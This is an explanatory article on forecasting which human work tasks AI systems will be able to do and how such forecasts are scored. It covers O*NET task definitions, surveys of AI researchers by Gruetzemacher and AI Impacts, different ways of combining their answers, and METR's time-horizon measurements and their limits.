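# Forecasting how AI will perform on particular human tasks, and scoring the forecasts

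## What counts as a human task, and what is being predicted about it?

Forecasts of AI task performance predict which pieces of human work AI systems will be able to do, how well, and by when. Some come from surveys of AI researchers and others from statistical models that extrapolate from past test results. A task is smaller than an occupation. For example, translating a contract is one task within a translator's job. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, writes in a literature review that such forecasts could help people anticipate how much will be invested in AI and help governments prepare for workers having to change what they do.

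Economists used the task as their unit for studying automation well before the current wave of AI. The economist David Autor, whose 2013 definition Epoch AI cites, calls a task "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as moving an object or performing a calculation. The unit is useful because machines seldom take over a whole occupation. Secretaries and software engineers still exist, although technology has changed most of what they do. Autor and co-authors found in 2003 that American work had moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, mostly within occupations whose titles stayed the same.

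### Jobs, tasks and task instances

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people attending three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. It defines human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". It treats a job as a bundle of such tasks, so AI might be able to do half the tasks that a lawyer typically performs and still be unable to replace the lawyer.

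The word "paid" in the definition excludes housework and caring for one's own children, and "currently" excludes work that people invent after the date of the survey. The definition gives no rule for where one task ends and the next begins.

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, draws those boundaries by hand. The August 2026 release of its *Task Statements* contains 18,838 short task descriptions for 923 occupations, or about 20 per occupation. Each description belongs to exactly one occupation. O\*NET labels a task "core" if at least 67% of the workers it surveys call it relevant and they rate its importance at 3 or more out of 5 on average. Other tasks are "supplemental".

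About 75,300 people in the United States work as interpreters or translators, and O\*NET's *Interpreters and Translators* breaks their work into 17 tasks. One is reading written material and rewriting it in another language, which is probably what most people picture when they hear that computers can translate. Others include consulting dictionaries, checking technical terms, proofreading, keeping confidences, agreeing fees with clients and travelling with tourists. In a 2024 listing, O\*NET classed eight of the tasks as core and nine as supplemental. Written translation was supplemental and had a lower importance score than consulting dictionaries, probably because the occupation also includes interpreters, many of whom work only with speech or signing.

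A person doing written translation works on a particular text, such as a 12-page lease that must be translated from Portuguese into English by Friday. Translating that lease is a task instance, a concrete example of the task with its own inputs and expected output. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the task of writing prose from the instance of writing the third chapter of a particular novel. AI systems succeed or fail on instances. The claim that AI can do a task generalises over many instances, so it needs a sample of them and a success threshold, meaning the quality or success rate at which the task counts as done.

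### Two meanings of "unique"

In the 2018 definition, "unique" means counted once, so written translation is one unique task whether three people do it or three million. In everyday English the word can also mean unprecedented, which describes some paid work, such as deciphering a letter in a dialect that has left almost no other records. This section calls that kind of work a "one-off task", meaning a task with no close precedent on which anyone has tested AI. The two ideas are independent. Translating business letters, for example, is a unique task in the counting sense but is far from a one-off. The difference matters to forecasters because there may be years of test results for translating business letters and none for deciphering the rare dialect.

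O\*NET's task statements overlap because each belongs to a single occupation, so similar work is described in different words for different occupations. O\*NET's *Job Duties Custom List 23-1011.00* lists one task for lawyers, searching legal records to write opinions or establish ownership, with closely related tasks from other occupations, such as examining property titles for unpaid taxes. To deal with this repetition, O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* links the statements to broader "detailed work activities", each covering several statements. O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists 2,087 of these activities. One that applies to interpreters and translators is "Translate information for others", which as worded includes speech, signing and text. The number of tasks in the economy is therefore about 19,000 if one counts statements, or about 2,000 if one counts detailed work activities.

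### What a percentage of tasks measures

Suppose an AI system can do written translation but nothing else that interpreters and translators do. It can do one of the 17 tasks O\*NET lists for them, or 6%. The line for that task mentions legal documents, scientific works and news reports. If each had its own line, the same system could do three of 19 tasks, or 16%, without having improved.

The choice of unit has changed published results by much more than that. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations machines could fully automate, extrapolated the answers to other occupations, and concluded that about half of US employment was at high risk. Arntz and co-authors redid the analysis in 2016 using the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and put the high-risk share at 9% across OECD countries. The two figures cover different countries, but Epoch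 AI reports that studies of individual tasks typically found much smaller high-risk shares.

Even with a fixed list of tasks, someone has to decide how much each one counts. In an invented example, a freelance linguist works 40 hours a week interpreting in court, translating documents and proofreading other people's translations, and charges a different rate for each. AI can do the translating and the proofreading.

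| Task | Hours a week | Rate per hour | Weekly pay | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting in court | 24 | $70 | $1,680 | No |
| Translating documents | 12 | $30 | $360 | Yes |
| Proofreading | 4 | $15 | $60 | Yes |
| Total | 40 | | $2,100 | |

AI does two of the three tasks, or 67% of the job by count. Those two tasks take 16 of the 40 hours, or 40%, and account for $420 of the $2,100 in pay, or 20%. All three figures are correct, and a headline could use any of them. If AI could do only the court work, the order would reverse, to 33% by count, 60% by hours and 80% by pay.

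Researchers have not agreed on how to weight the tasks in an occupation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list ten earlier studies that used importance ratings, frequency, combinations of the two, or a language model's estimate of working time. A 2024 study by Eloundou and co-authors weighted core tasks at 1 and supplemental tasks at 0.5. By that rule, written translation would be 4% of its occupation (0.5 out of 12.5). Importance is a poor proxy for time. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising their instruments as highly important, but presumably spend far longer cutting hair.

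Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the time directly. The hours that a worker spends on a task each day are

hours on task = (times done per day) × (hours per instance),

and across all the tasks in an occupation these must add up to a working day, which they set at 7 hours to allow for breaks and unlisted activities. O\*NET's worker surveys supply the frequencies. No public dataset supplies the durations, so they had a language model judge, pair by pair, which of two tasks takes longer, and then solved for durations that fit both the ranking and the 7-hour day.

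In their results, weighting tasks by working time changes how exposed some real occupations appear. By Eloundou's weights, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are "exposed" to AI, but those tasks (writing treatment plans, keeping records, making referrals) take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. For forest and conservation workers, the exposed share falls from 29% of tasks to about 4% of time. For actuaries, it rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time, because a few analytical tasks take up most of their day. Of the 25 occupations ranked as most exposed by the older weights, 11 drop out of the top 25 when tasks are weighted by time.

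A task counts as "exposed" if AI would save a worker a good part of the time it takes, even if AI can't do it alone. The time shares are estimates, so the direction of the shifts is easier to believe than an exact figure like 89%. For 64% of occupations, no set of durations satisfied the whole ranking, and the researchers had to drop part of it. When they asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks by duration, the correlation with the estimated ranking was between 0.50 and 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

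The 2018 definition counts each unique task once. A respondent who says that AI can do 60% of human tasks is therefore not claiming that it can do the same share of work measured by hours or wages. Epoch AI notes that the survey defined neither "automatable" nor its percentages. Two respondents with identical views about AI could have given quite different answers because one divided work into finer tasks than the other.

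### What a forecast can state

A forecast about AI and human tasks can take four forms, and the lease translation can illustrate each:

- It can give a success rate at a date. By the end of 2027 the best system will translate 85% of a stated sample of leases acceptably.
- It can give the date when a system crosses a threshold. Some system will first reach 95% on that sample in 2029. A stated task and performance level of this sort is a milestone.
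- It can give the share of tasks that AI passes. By 2030 AI will meet the threshold on 60% of the tasks in O\*NET's list for translators.
- It can give the result on one instance. The system will translate this particular lease without any error that alters what the tenant owes.

The first three are related arithmetically. If *p*ᵢ(*t*) is the success rate on task *i* at time *t*, and θ is the success threshold, the crossing date is the earliest *t* at which *p*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ θ. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of task *i*, the share passed at time *t* is the total weight of the tasks with *p*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ θ, divided by the total weight of all the tasks. Anyone who knows the success rates can calculate the dates and the shares, but only after choosing θ and the weights. If a system succeeds 55%, 80% and 96% of the time on three equally weighted tasks, it passes all three at a threshold of 50%, two at 75% and one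 at 95%.

A system's success rate on a task does not determine how it will do on a particular instance. For example, if three quarters of the leases in a sample are in Spanish and the rest are in Quechua, a system that correctly translates 98% of the Spanish leases and 26% of the Quechua ones has an overall success rate of 80%. Its chance of correctly translating a Quechua lease is closer to 26%.

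Gruetzemacher and colleagues used several forms of question. They asked what share of human tasks AI could feasibly complete at the time, in five years and in ten. They also asked for the dates when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks "at or above the level of a typical human". For 90% and 99%, they asked separately about many specialised systems working collectively and about a single broadly capable system, because this distinction changes the forecast even when the tasks and the threshold stay the same. They asked some respondents about a single event, namely how likely OpenAI was to beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2.

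### Capability and adoption

All four forms concern what AI *can* do. Whether anyone will use it also depends on cost, regulation, incentives and how much an employer must reorganize to fit the system in. A hospital may keep paying interpreters for years after a machine has matched them, because the law requires a certified human or because patients prefer one. Epoch AI found that most methods of predicting automation estimate technical capability and leave out these other factors.

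The review criticises that habit because predictions that ignore deployment can be vague and hard to prove wrong, and because the best evidence that a machine can do a task is that someone is using it to do the task. The criticism has some merit, since a claim that AI could do a task "in principle" can be maintained however many years pass without any AI doing it. But a forecaster can fix this without predicting adoption, by naming a set of instances of the task and a threshold in advance. A test can then settle the claim before any employer has bought the system.

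Capability also comes in degrees. Epoch AI distinguishes between full automation (the technology performs the task), partial automation (it makes a worker faster), and deskilling (it lets a less skilled worker do the task). Much of the literature does not distinguish between these. Eloundou and co-authors, for instance, rated tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. By that measure, AI succeeds at translation if it lets a translator work twice as fast, even if it can't do the translation unaided.

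### Probabilities, medians, log-odds and calibration

Most forecasts give the probability of an outcome, and in this field the outcome is often a percentage too. "There is a 70% chance that some system will succeed on at least 80% of these leases by 2028" contains a forecaster's confidence (70%) and a system's success rate (80%). If a system succeeds on 85% of the leases by then, the event has happened, and the 70% was how sure the forecaster was beforehand.

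A forecaster predicting a date can spread the probability over many years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked each respondent how many years it would be until a scenario had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened, and fitted a smooth curve through the three answers. The 50% answer is the median of that respondent's forecast, the date they think the scenario is equally likely to happen before or after.

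Surveys then usually report the median *across* respondents, which is the middle answer when all are ranked. The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme replies, but it does not show how widely respondents disagreed. For AI able to do half of human tasks, the median of the 50% answers was 10 years and the mean was about 22.

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability or success rate *p*. The odds are *p*/(1−*p*), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 99% about 4.6. Forecasters use log-odds because they have no upper limit, whereas a rising straight line drawn through percentages eventually passes 100%. A system that starts at 50% and gains one unit of log-odds a year goes to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. On this scale, going from 90% to 99%, which cuts failures from one in ten to one in a hundred, is also a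 much bigger change than going from 50% to 59%.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives each of a hundred milestones a 70% chance and about 70 are reached, they are well calibrated at 70%. One outcome shows almost nothing about calibration, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four short-term "calibration questions" to gauge their respondents' forecasting skill. Four answers per person are far too few to establish anyone's calibration, but they can be used to calculate a measure of error such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened.

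## What have AI researchers predicted about particular tasks?

In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked AI researchers what share of all human tasks AI could do. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Forecasts for specific tasks show which of them researchers expect AI to do first, which a forecast of the overall share doesn't, but the tasks on the list cover only a tiny part of paid work.

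### Shares of all human tasks

Gruetzemacher and colleagues picked attendees to survey at random at two Stockholm conferences, one on machine learning and one on AI in general, and at a Prague event on human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 203 responses, of which 164 were complete.

The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. These are single numbers with no probability attached. The questions about dates did ask for probabilities. The median answers, in years from 2018, were:

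| What AI can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of human tasks, many specialised systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of human tasks, many specialised systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of human tasks, one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of human tasks, many specialised systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of human tasks, one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The shares and the dates roughly agree. If the share rises steadily from 40% after five years to 60% after ten, it reaches 50% after seven and a half years, while the median date for half of human tasks was ten years away. Respondents expected slower progress after that, with AI taking another 15 years to get from half of tasks to 90%, and 25 more to reach 99%.

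Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers read as "never". All 15 did so for both 99% scenarios, but only five did so for half of human tasks.

The people recruited in Prague, who had chosen to attend an event about human-level AI, gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than those recruited in Stockholm. The Prague group made up 45 of the 164 respondents, so the medians depend partly on how many of that group replied.

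### Named tasks

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report the first AI Impacts survey. They contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 authors responded. The survey covered 32 named tasks, but each respondent saw only a random few, so some tasks received as few as 24 answers.

The third survey, conducted in autumn 2023, was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six venues. The list had grown to 39 tasks, and each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of them, which gave about 250 estimates per task. AI Impacts kept all the tasks from 2016, even if it thought AI could already do them.

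Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose to. They were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. If a leading lab could build a good laundry-folding robot in 11 months but prefers to work on chatbots, folding laundry is already feasible, although no such robot exists. A task can therefore become feasible well before anyone demonstrates it, and nobody may notice when it does.

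In 2016, respondents as a group gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible for AI within ten years. They expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and writing a bestselling book by 2049. They also predicted when AI would outperform humans in some whole occupations, including truck driving (2027), retail sales (2031) and surgery (2053).

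The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to do most of the listed tasks soon. They thought it had at least an even chance by 2028 of coding a payment processing site from scratch, of producing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician, and of downloading and fine-tuning a large language model without human help. Within ten years, they expected it to fold laundry and to beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Grace and colleagues list six tasks that respondents expected to be more than ten years away, although elsewhere in the paper they count only four.

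| Task in the 2023 survey | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

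Five of the six are mathematics or scientific research. Respondents expected AI to manage ordinary writing, coding and music much earlier. Among physical tasks, they expected it to fold laundry years before it could wire a house. That may be because clothes are much the same everywhere, while an electrician has to work out how each building is put together.

### How the dates moved between surveys

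The expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that were in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and later for the other 11. On average, the date moved one year earlier. Because a year had also passed, the expected wait shortened by about two years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys.

AI Impacts also asks about two much broader milestones. It uses "high-level machine intelligence" for the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and "full automation of labor" for the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table shows the date by which respondents as a group gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

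| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which respondents expected machines to be able to do every task hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The dates for most of the named tasks couldn't have moved that far, because respondents already expected those tasks within a decade. The year by which respondents gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task followed a different pattern, moving from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2029 in the 2022 survey, then back to 2027 in the 2023 survey.

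AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the December 2024 survey. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 21% in 2016. It published the results in September 2026, more than 18 months after the survey. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

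In 2016 AI Impacts compared respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. A large bias from those characteristics is therefore unlikely, but people with strong views on AI may still have been more willing to answer.

Respondents' predictions varied with where they had studied, much more for some tasks than for others. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia predicted that machines would be able to do every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America predicted 74 years. For retail sales, the two groups predicted 10 and 20 years, and for truck driving, both predicted between 10 and 11. By 2023, the gap between respondents from Asia and everyone else on the question about every task was 11 years.

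### From answers to a date

The researchers calculated the 2023 survey's date of 2047 from all the respondents' answers in three steps, and few if any respondents gave that year themselves. The researchers calculated the dates for the named tasks in the same way.

First, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, a respondent might say that AI has a 10% chance of being able to wire a house within 3 years, a 50% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 23 years. AI Impacts (2022) told respondents that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their "current best guesses".

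Next, the researchers fit a smooth curve to the three points, so that they can read off a probability for any year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two numbers fix the curve: its shape and its scale. When the shape is 2 and the scale is θ years, the probability that the milestone has been reached by year *t* is

F(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/θ) × e^(−*t*/θ).

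Setting θ to 6 years gives 9% at 3 years, 50% at 10 and 90% at 23, very close to what the respondent said. It also gives 20% at 5 years, which nobody asked about. In practice the researchers pick the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities.

Finally, AI Impacts combines the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. It reports the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

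*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data to test how much the second and third steps affect the result. It finds that the result depends heavily on how the curves are combined and only slightly on which type of curve is used.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points, and some of the fits are poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. This happens because the fitting method measures error by squared gaps, so the step from 90% to 99.98% counts as a small error even though it multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that go exactly through all three points. The combined forecast barely changed, presumably because errors for individual respondents largely cancel out.

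To see why the last step matters more, take three invented respondents who disagree about a task.

| | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 40% |
| Ben | 30% | 97% |
| Chloe | 95% | 99% |
| Mean | 48% | 79% |
| Median | 30% | 97% |

Chloe's confidence pulls the mean well above the median at 10 years, and Ana's doubts pull it well below at 30 years. The mean therefore spreads the forecast over more years than the median does. Adamczewski found this pattern for all six milestones he examined: all tasks, all occupations and four individual jobs.

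Taking the mean of people's forecasts in years doesn't work. In 2023, the respondents whom AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance of automating all occupations gave a median answer of 70 years. The mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

Another option is to average the log-odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the log-odds method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the log-odds method gives 1.0%. Whether that is better depends on whether someone who says 0.1% has grounds for being so sure. Adamczewski could not use the method directly on the survey, since many fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% in any given year that a single respondent would decide the result.

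His preferred forecast takes the median and merges the answers about tasks with those about occupations. The years in which each version of the 2023 forecast reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance are:

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues give 2116 rather than 2110 as the 50% date for occupations. The last row differs from the others in both question and method, so it does not isolate the effect of using a median. But it does show that reasonable people can start with the same answers and report 50% dates decades apart. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean.

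He is more confident that a single curve hides too much disagreement. He calculates that a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

The method also affects comparisons between surveys. Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted gamma curves too, but combined them by taking the median, so differences between their 2018 results and those from AI Impacts can reflect the method as well as respondents' opinions. For one broad system able to do 99% of human tasks, their combined curve reaches 50% probability after 56 years. The median of the respondents' own 50% answers was 50 years, and the mean was 106.

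### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks for the three pairs in two ways. It asks half of the respondents how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened (fixed-probabilities questions). It asks the other half how likely the milestone is within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 (fixed-years questions). Both formats cover points on the same curve, so someone with settled views should give matching answers whichever way they were asked.

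The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions produced different forecasts. For example, when asked about composing a song good enough to reach the US top forty, respondents with the fixed-probabilities question gave a median of 10 years for a 50% chance, while those with the fixed-years question gave only a 27.5% chance at 10 years. The two probabilities differ by about one unit of log-odds.

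Across the surveys, respondents gave earlier forecasts when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast for a 50% chance of machines that can do every task was 17 years away when respondents were asked for a year and 34 years away when they were asked for a probability. For retail sales, about 85% of the people asked to name a year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier, but half of those asked for the probability by 2043 said 50% or less.

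Nobody has established why, but the numbers in the question may act as hints. Someone who reads "10, 20 and 50 years" may assume that the answer lies somewhere in that range and keep the 10-year probability low to leave room for the later ones. Someone asked for a year sees no such numbers and may think of a round number such as 10.

It is also unclear which way of asking gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that earlier forecasting research had found similar differences but had not settled which version is more accurate. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight, so if one is much more accurate, the combined date is less accurate than it could be.

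The effect can't explain why the forecasts moved between 2022 and 2023, because even the later of the two all-tasks figures from 2023, 34 years, is shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. But it does affect how to read the 2018 survey, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only fixed-probabilities questions for their dates. Going by the AI Impacts results, they would probably have received later dates if they had fixed the years and asked for probabilities instead.

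### All tasks and all occupations

The gap between the two broad milestones is even larger. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 56 years in the December 2024 survey.

This is odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do everything a lawyer does in a week better and more cheaply than the lawyer, it is hard to see what would stop them from doing the lawyer's job. The definitions also rule out some obvious answers, since both include instructions for respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

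Grace and colleagues say that they don't know the reason, and they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People answering about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters.
- People answering about occupations had first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
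- They may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.
- They may have answered about adoption in spite of the instruction.

The individual answers suggest that disruption isn't the main cause of the gap, because the gap already appears in the near term. Adamczewski shows that respondents asked fixed-probabilities questions gave a median of 5 years for a 10% chance of machines doing all tasks, and 40 years for a 10% chance of machines doing all occupations. A war or a collapse in funding would have to be very likely, and very soon, to explain that gap.

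The answers about occupations are also split. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%, but no such division in the answers about tasks. This could be because some respondents answered about what machines could do and others about whether people would let them do it. But respondents who understand a question the same way can also disagree sharply about the facts, so the split is only weak evidence that some misread it.

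AI Impacts could easily test the effect of thinking about hard cases by asking half of the respondents about all occupations before mentioning any particular job. In 2023, the jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last to become automatable were often close to their own. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

The 2023 respondents put publishable theorems 22 years away and every task that human workers do only 24 years away. The small gap is puzzling, because AI can't do every task until it can do the hardest one. Respondents would have had to believe that almost nothing people are paid to do is much harder for AI than publishable mathematics. It seems more likely that they pictured typical tasks when they read "every task", and the hardest jobs when they read "all occupations".

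Adamczewski combines the questions about tasks and occupations because he sees no good reason to prefer either. He also found that other accounts of the survey quote the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, so most readers have seen only the earlier date.

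## How well does the length of a task predict whether AI succeeds?

Forecasters can also test AI systems on tasks and extrapolate from the results, instead of asking researchers to predict dates. The best-known way to do this uses only one fact about each task, how long it takes a person. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced this method in 2025. On METR's software tasks, AI succeeds much less often as the tasks get longer. A larger study of written work found a far weaker relationship, and the two results lead to quite different forecasts.

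### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest, rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

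The researchers timed skilled professionals as they attempted the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable times. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task, letting it use tools and take many steps, and a program scored every run as a pass or a fail.

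For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to the results. In log-odds it is a straight line:

log-odds of success = β × log₁₀(*t*/*h*).

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. The slope β, which is negative, is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times longer. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are 0 and the success rate is 50%. A model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of −2 has a predicted success rate of 88% on a six-minute task and 12% on a ten-hour task. The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. For this model, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

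In a one-hour horizon, the hour is a measure of the task's difficulty, based on how long a person needs, and not the time the AI spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, notes that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They extrapolated this trend and estimated that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about 6.5 doublings, which at 207 days each would take 3.7 years from o3's release, until the end of 2028. The range is wide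 because the trend may have sped up in 2024 and because nobody knows how well the tasks represent real work.

### What length explains within METR's tasks

When Kwa and colleagues regressed the success rate, averaged across models, on the logarithm of task length, length accounted for about 80% of the variation. The relationship is strong, but the longest task is about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any measure of difficulty would distinguish naming a file from a day of engineering.

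Length predicts success much less well over a narrower range of task lengths. METR's GPT-5 agent has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve predicts roughly even odds on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of those tasks and failed every time on another third, while on the rest the result varied between runs. A forecaster who knew only the length would give each task about a 50% chance of success, which would be far off for most of them.

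*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of its length. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the paper finds that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost linearly elsewhere. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

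A task's length also depends on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues tested AI on some of METR's own software fixes and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A "two-hour task" in METR's sense takes two hours for a capable person who is new to the project.

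For some tasks, length may not predict success at all. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and success rate, and METR couldn't explain why. The same note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, so a horizon measured on one kind of work can't be applied to another.

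### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), METR needs both tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. It has been running out of tasks that models usually fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In February, it reported a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of the upper limit of its ability.

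With so little data on the longest tasks, estimates for them depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, which results on trivial tasks can change. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

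The same note reports that fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Task lengths are uncertain too. About 80% of METR's estimates for tasks without human times fall within a factor of four of the true length, and METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks in the suite the most.

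When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon plot in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. For an updated plot released in November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The article says some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks should help with measurements above 16 hours, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report on these tests, describes capabilities as getting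 harder to measure.

Errors in METR's human times affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon. If the times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded lengths of those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

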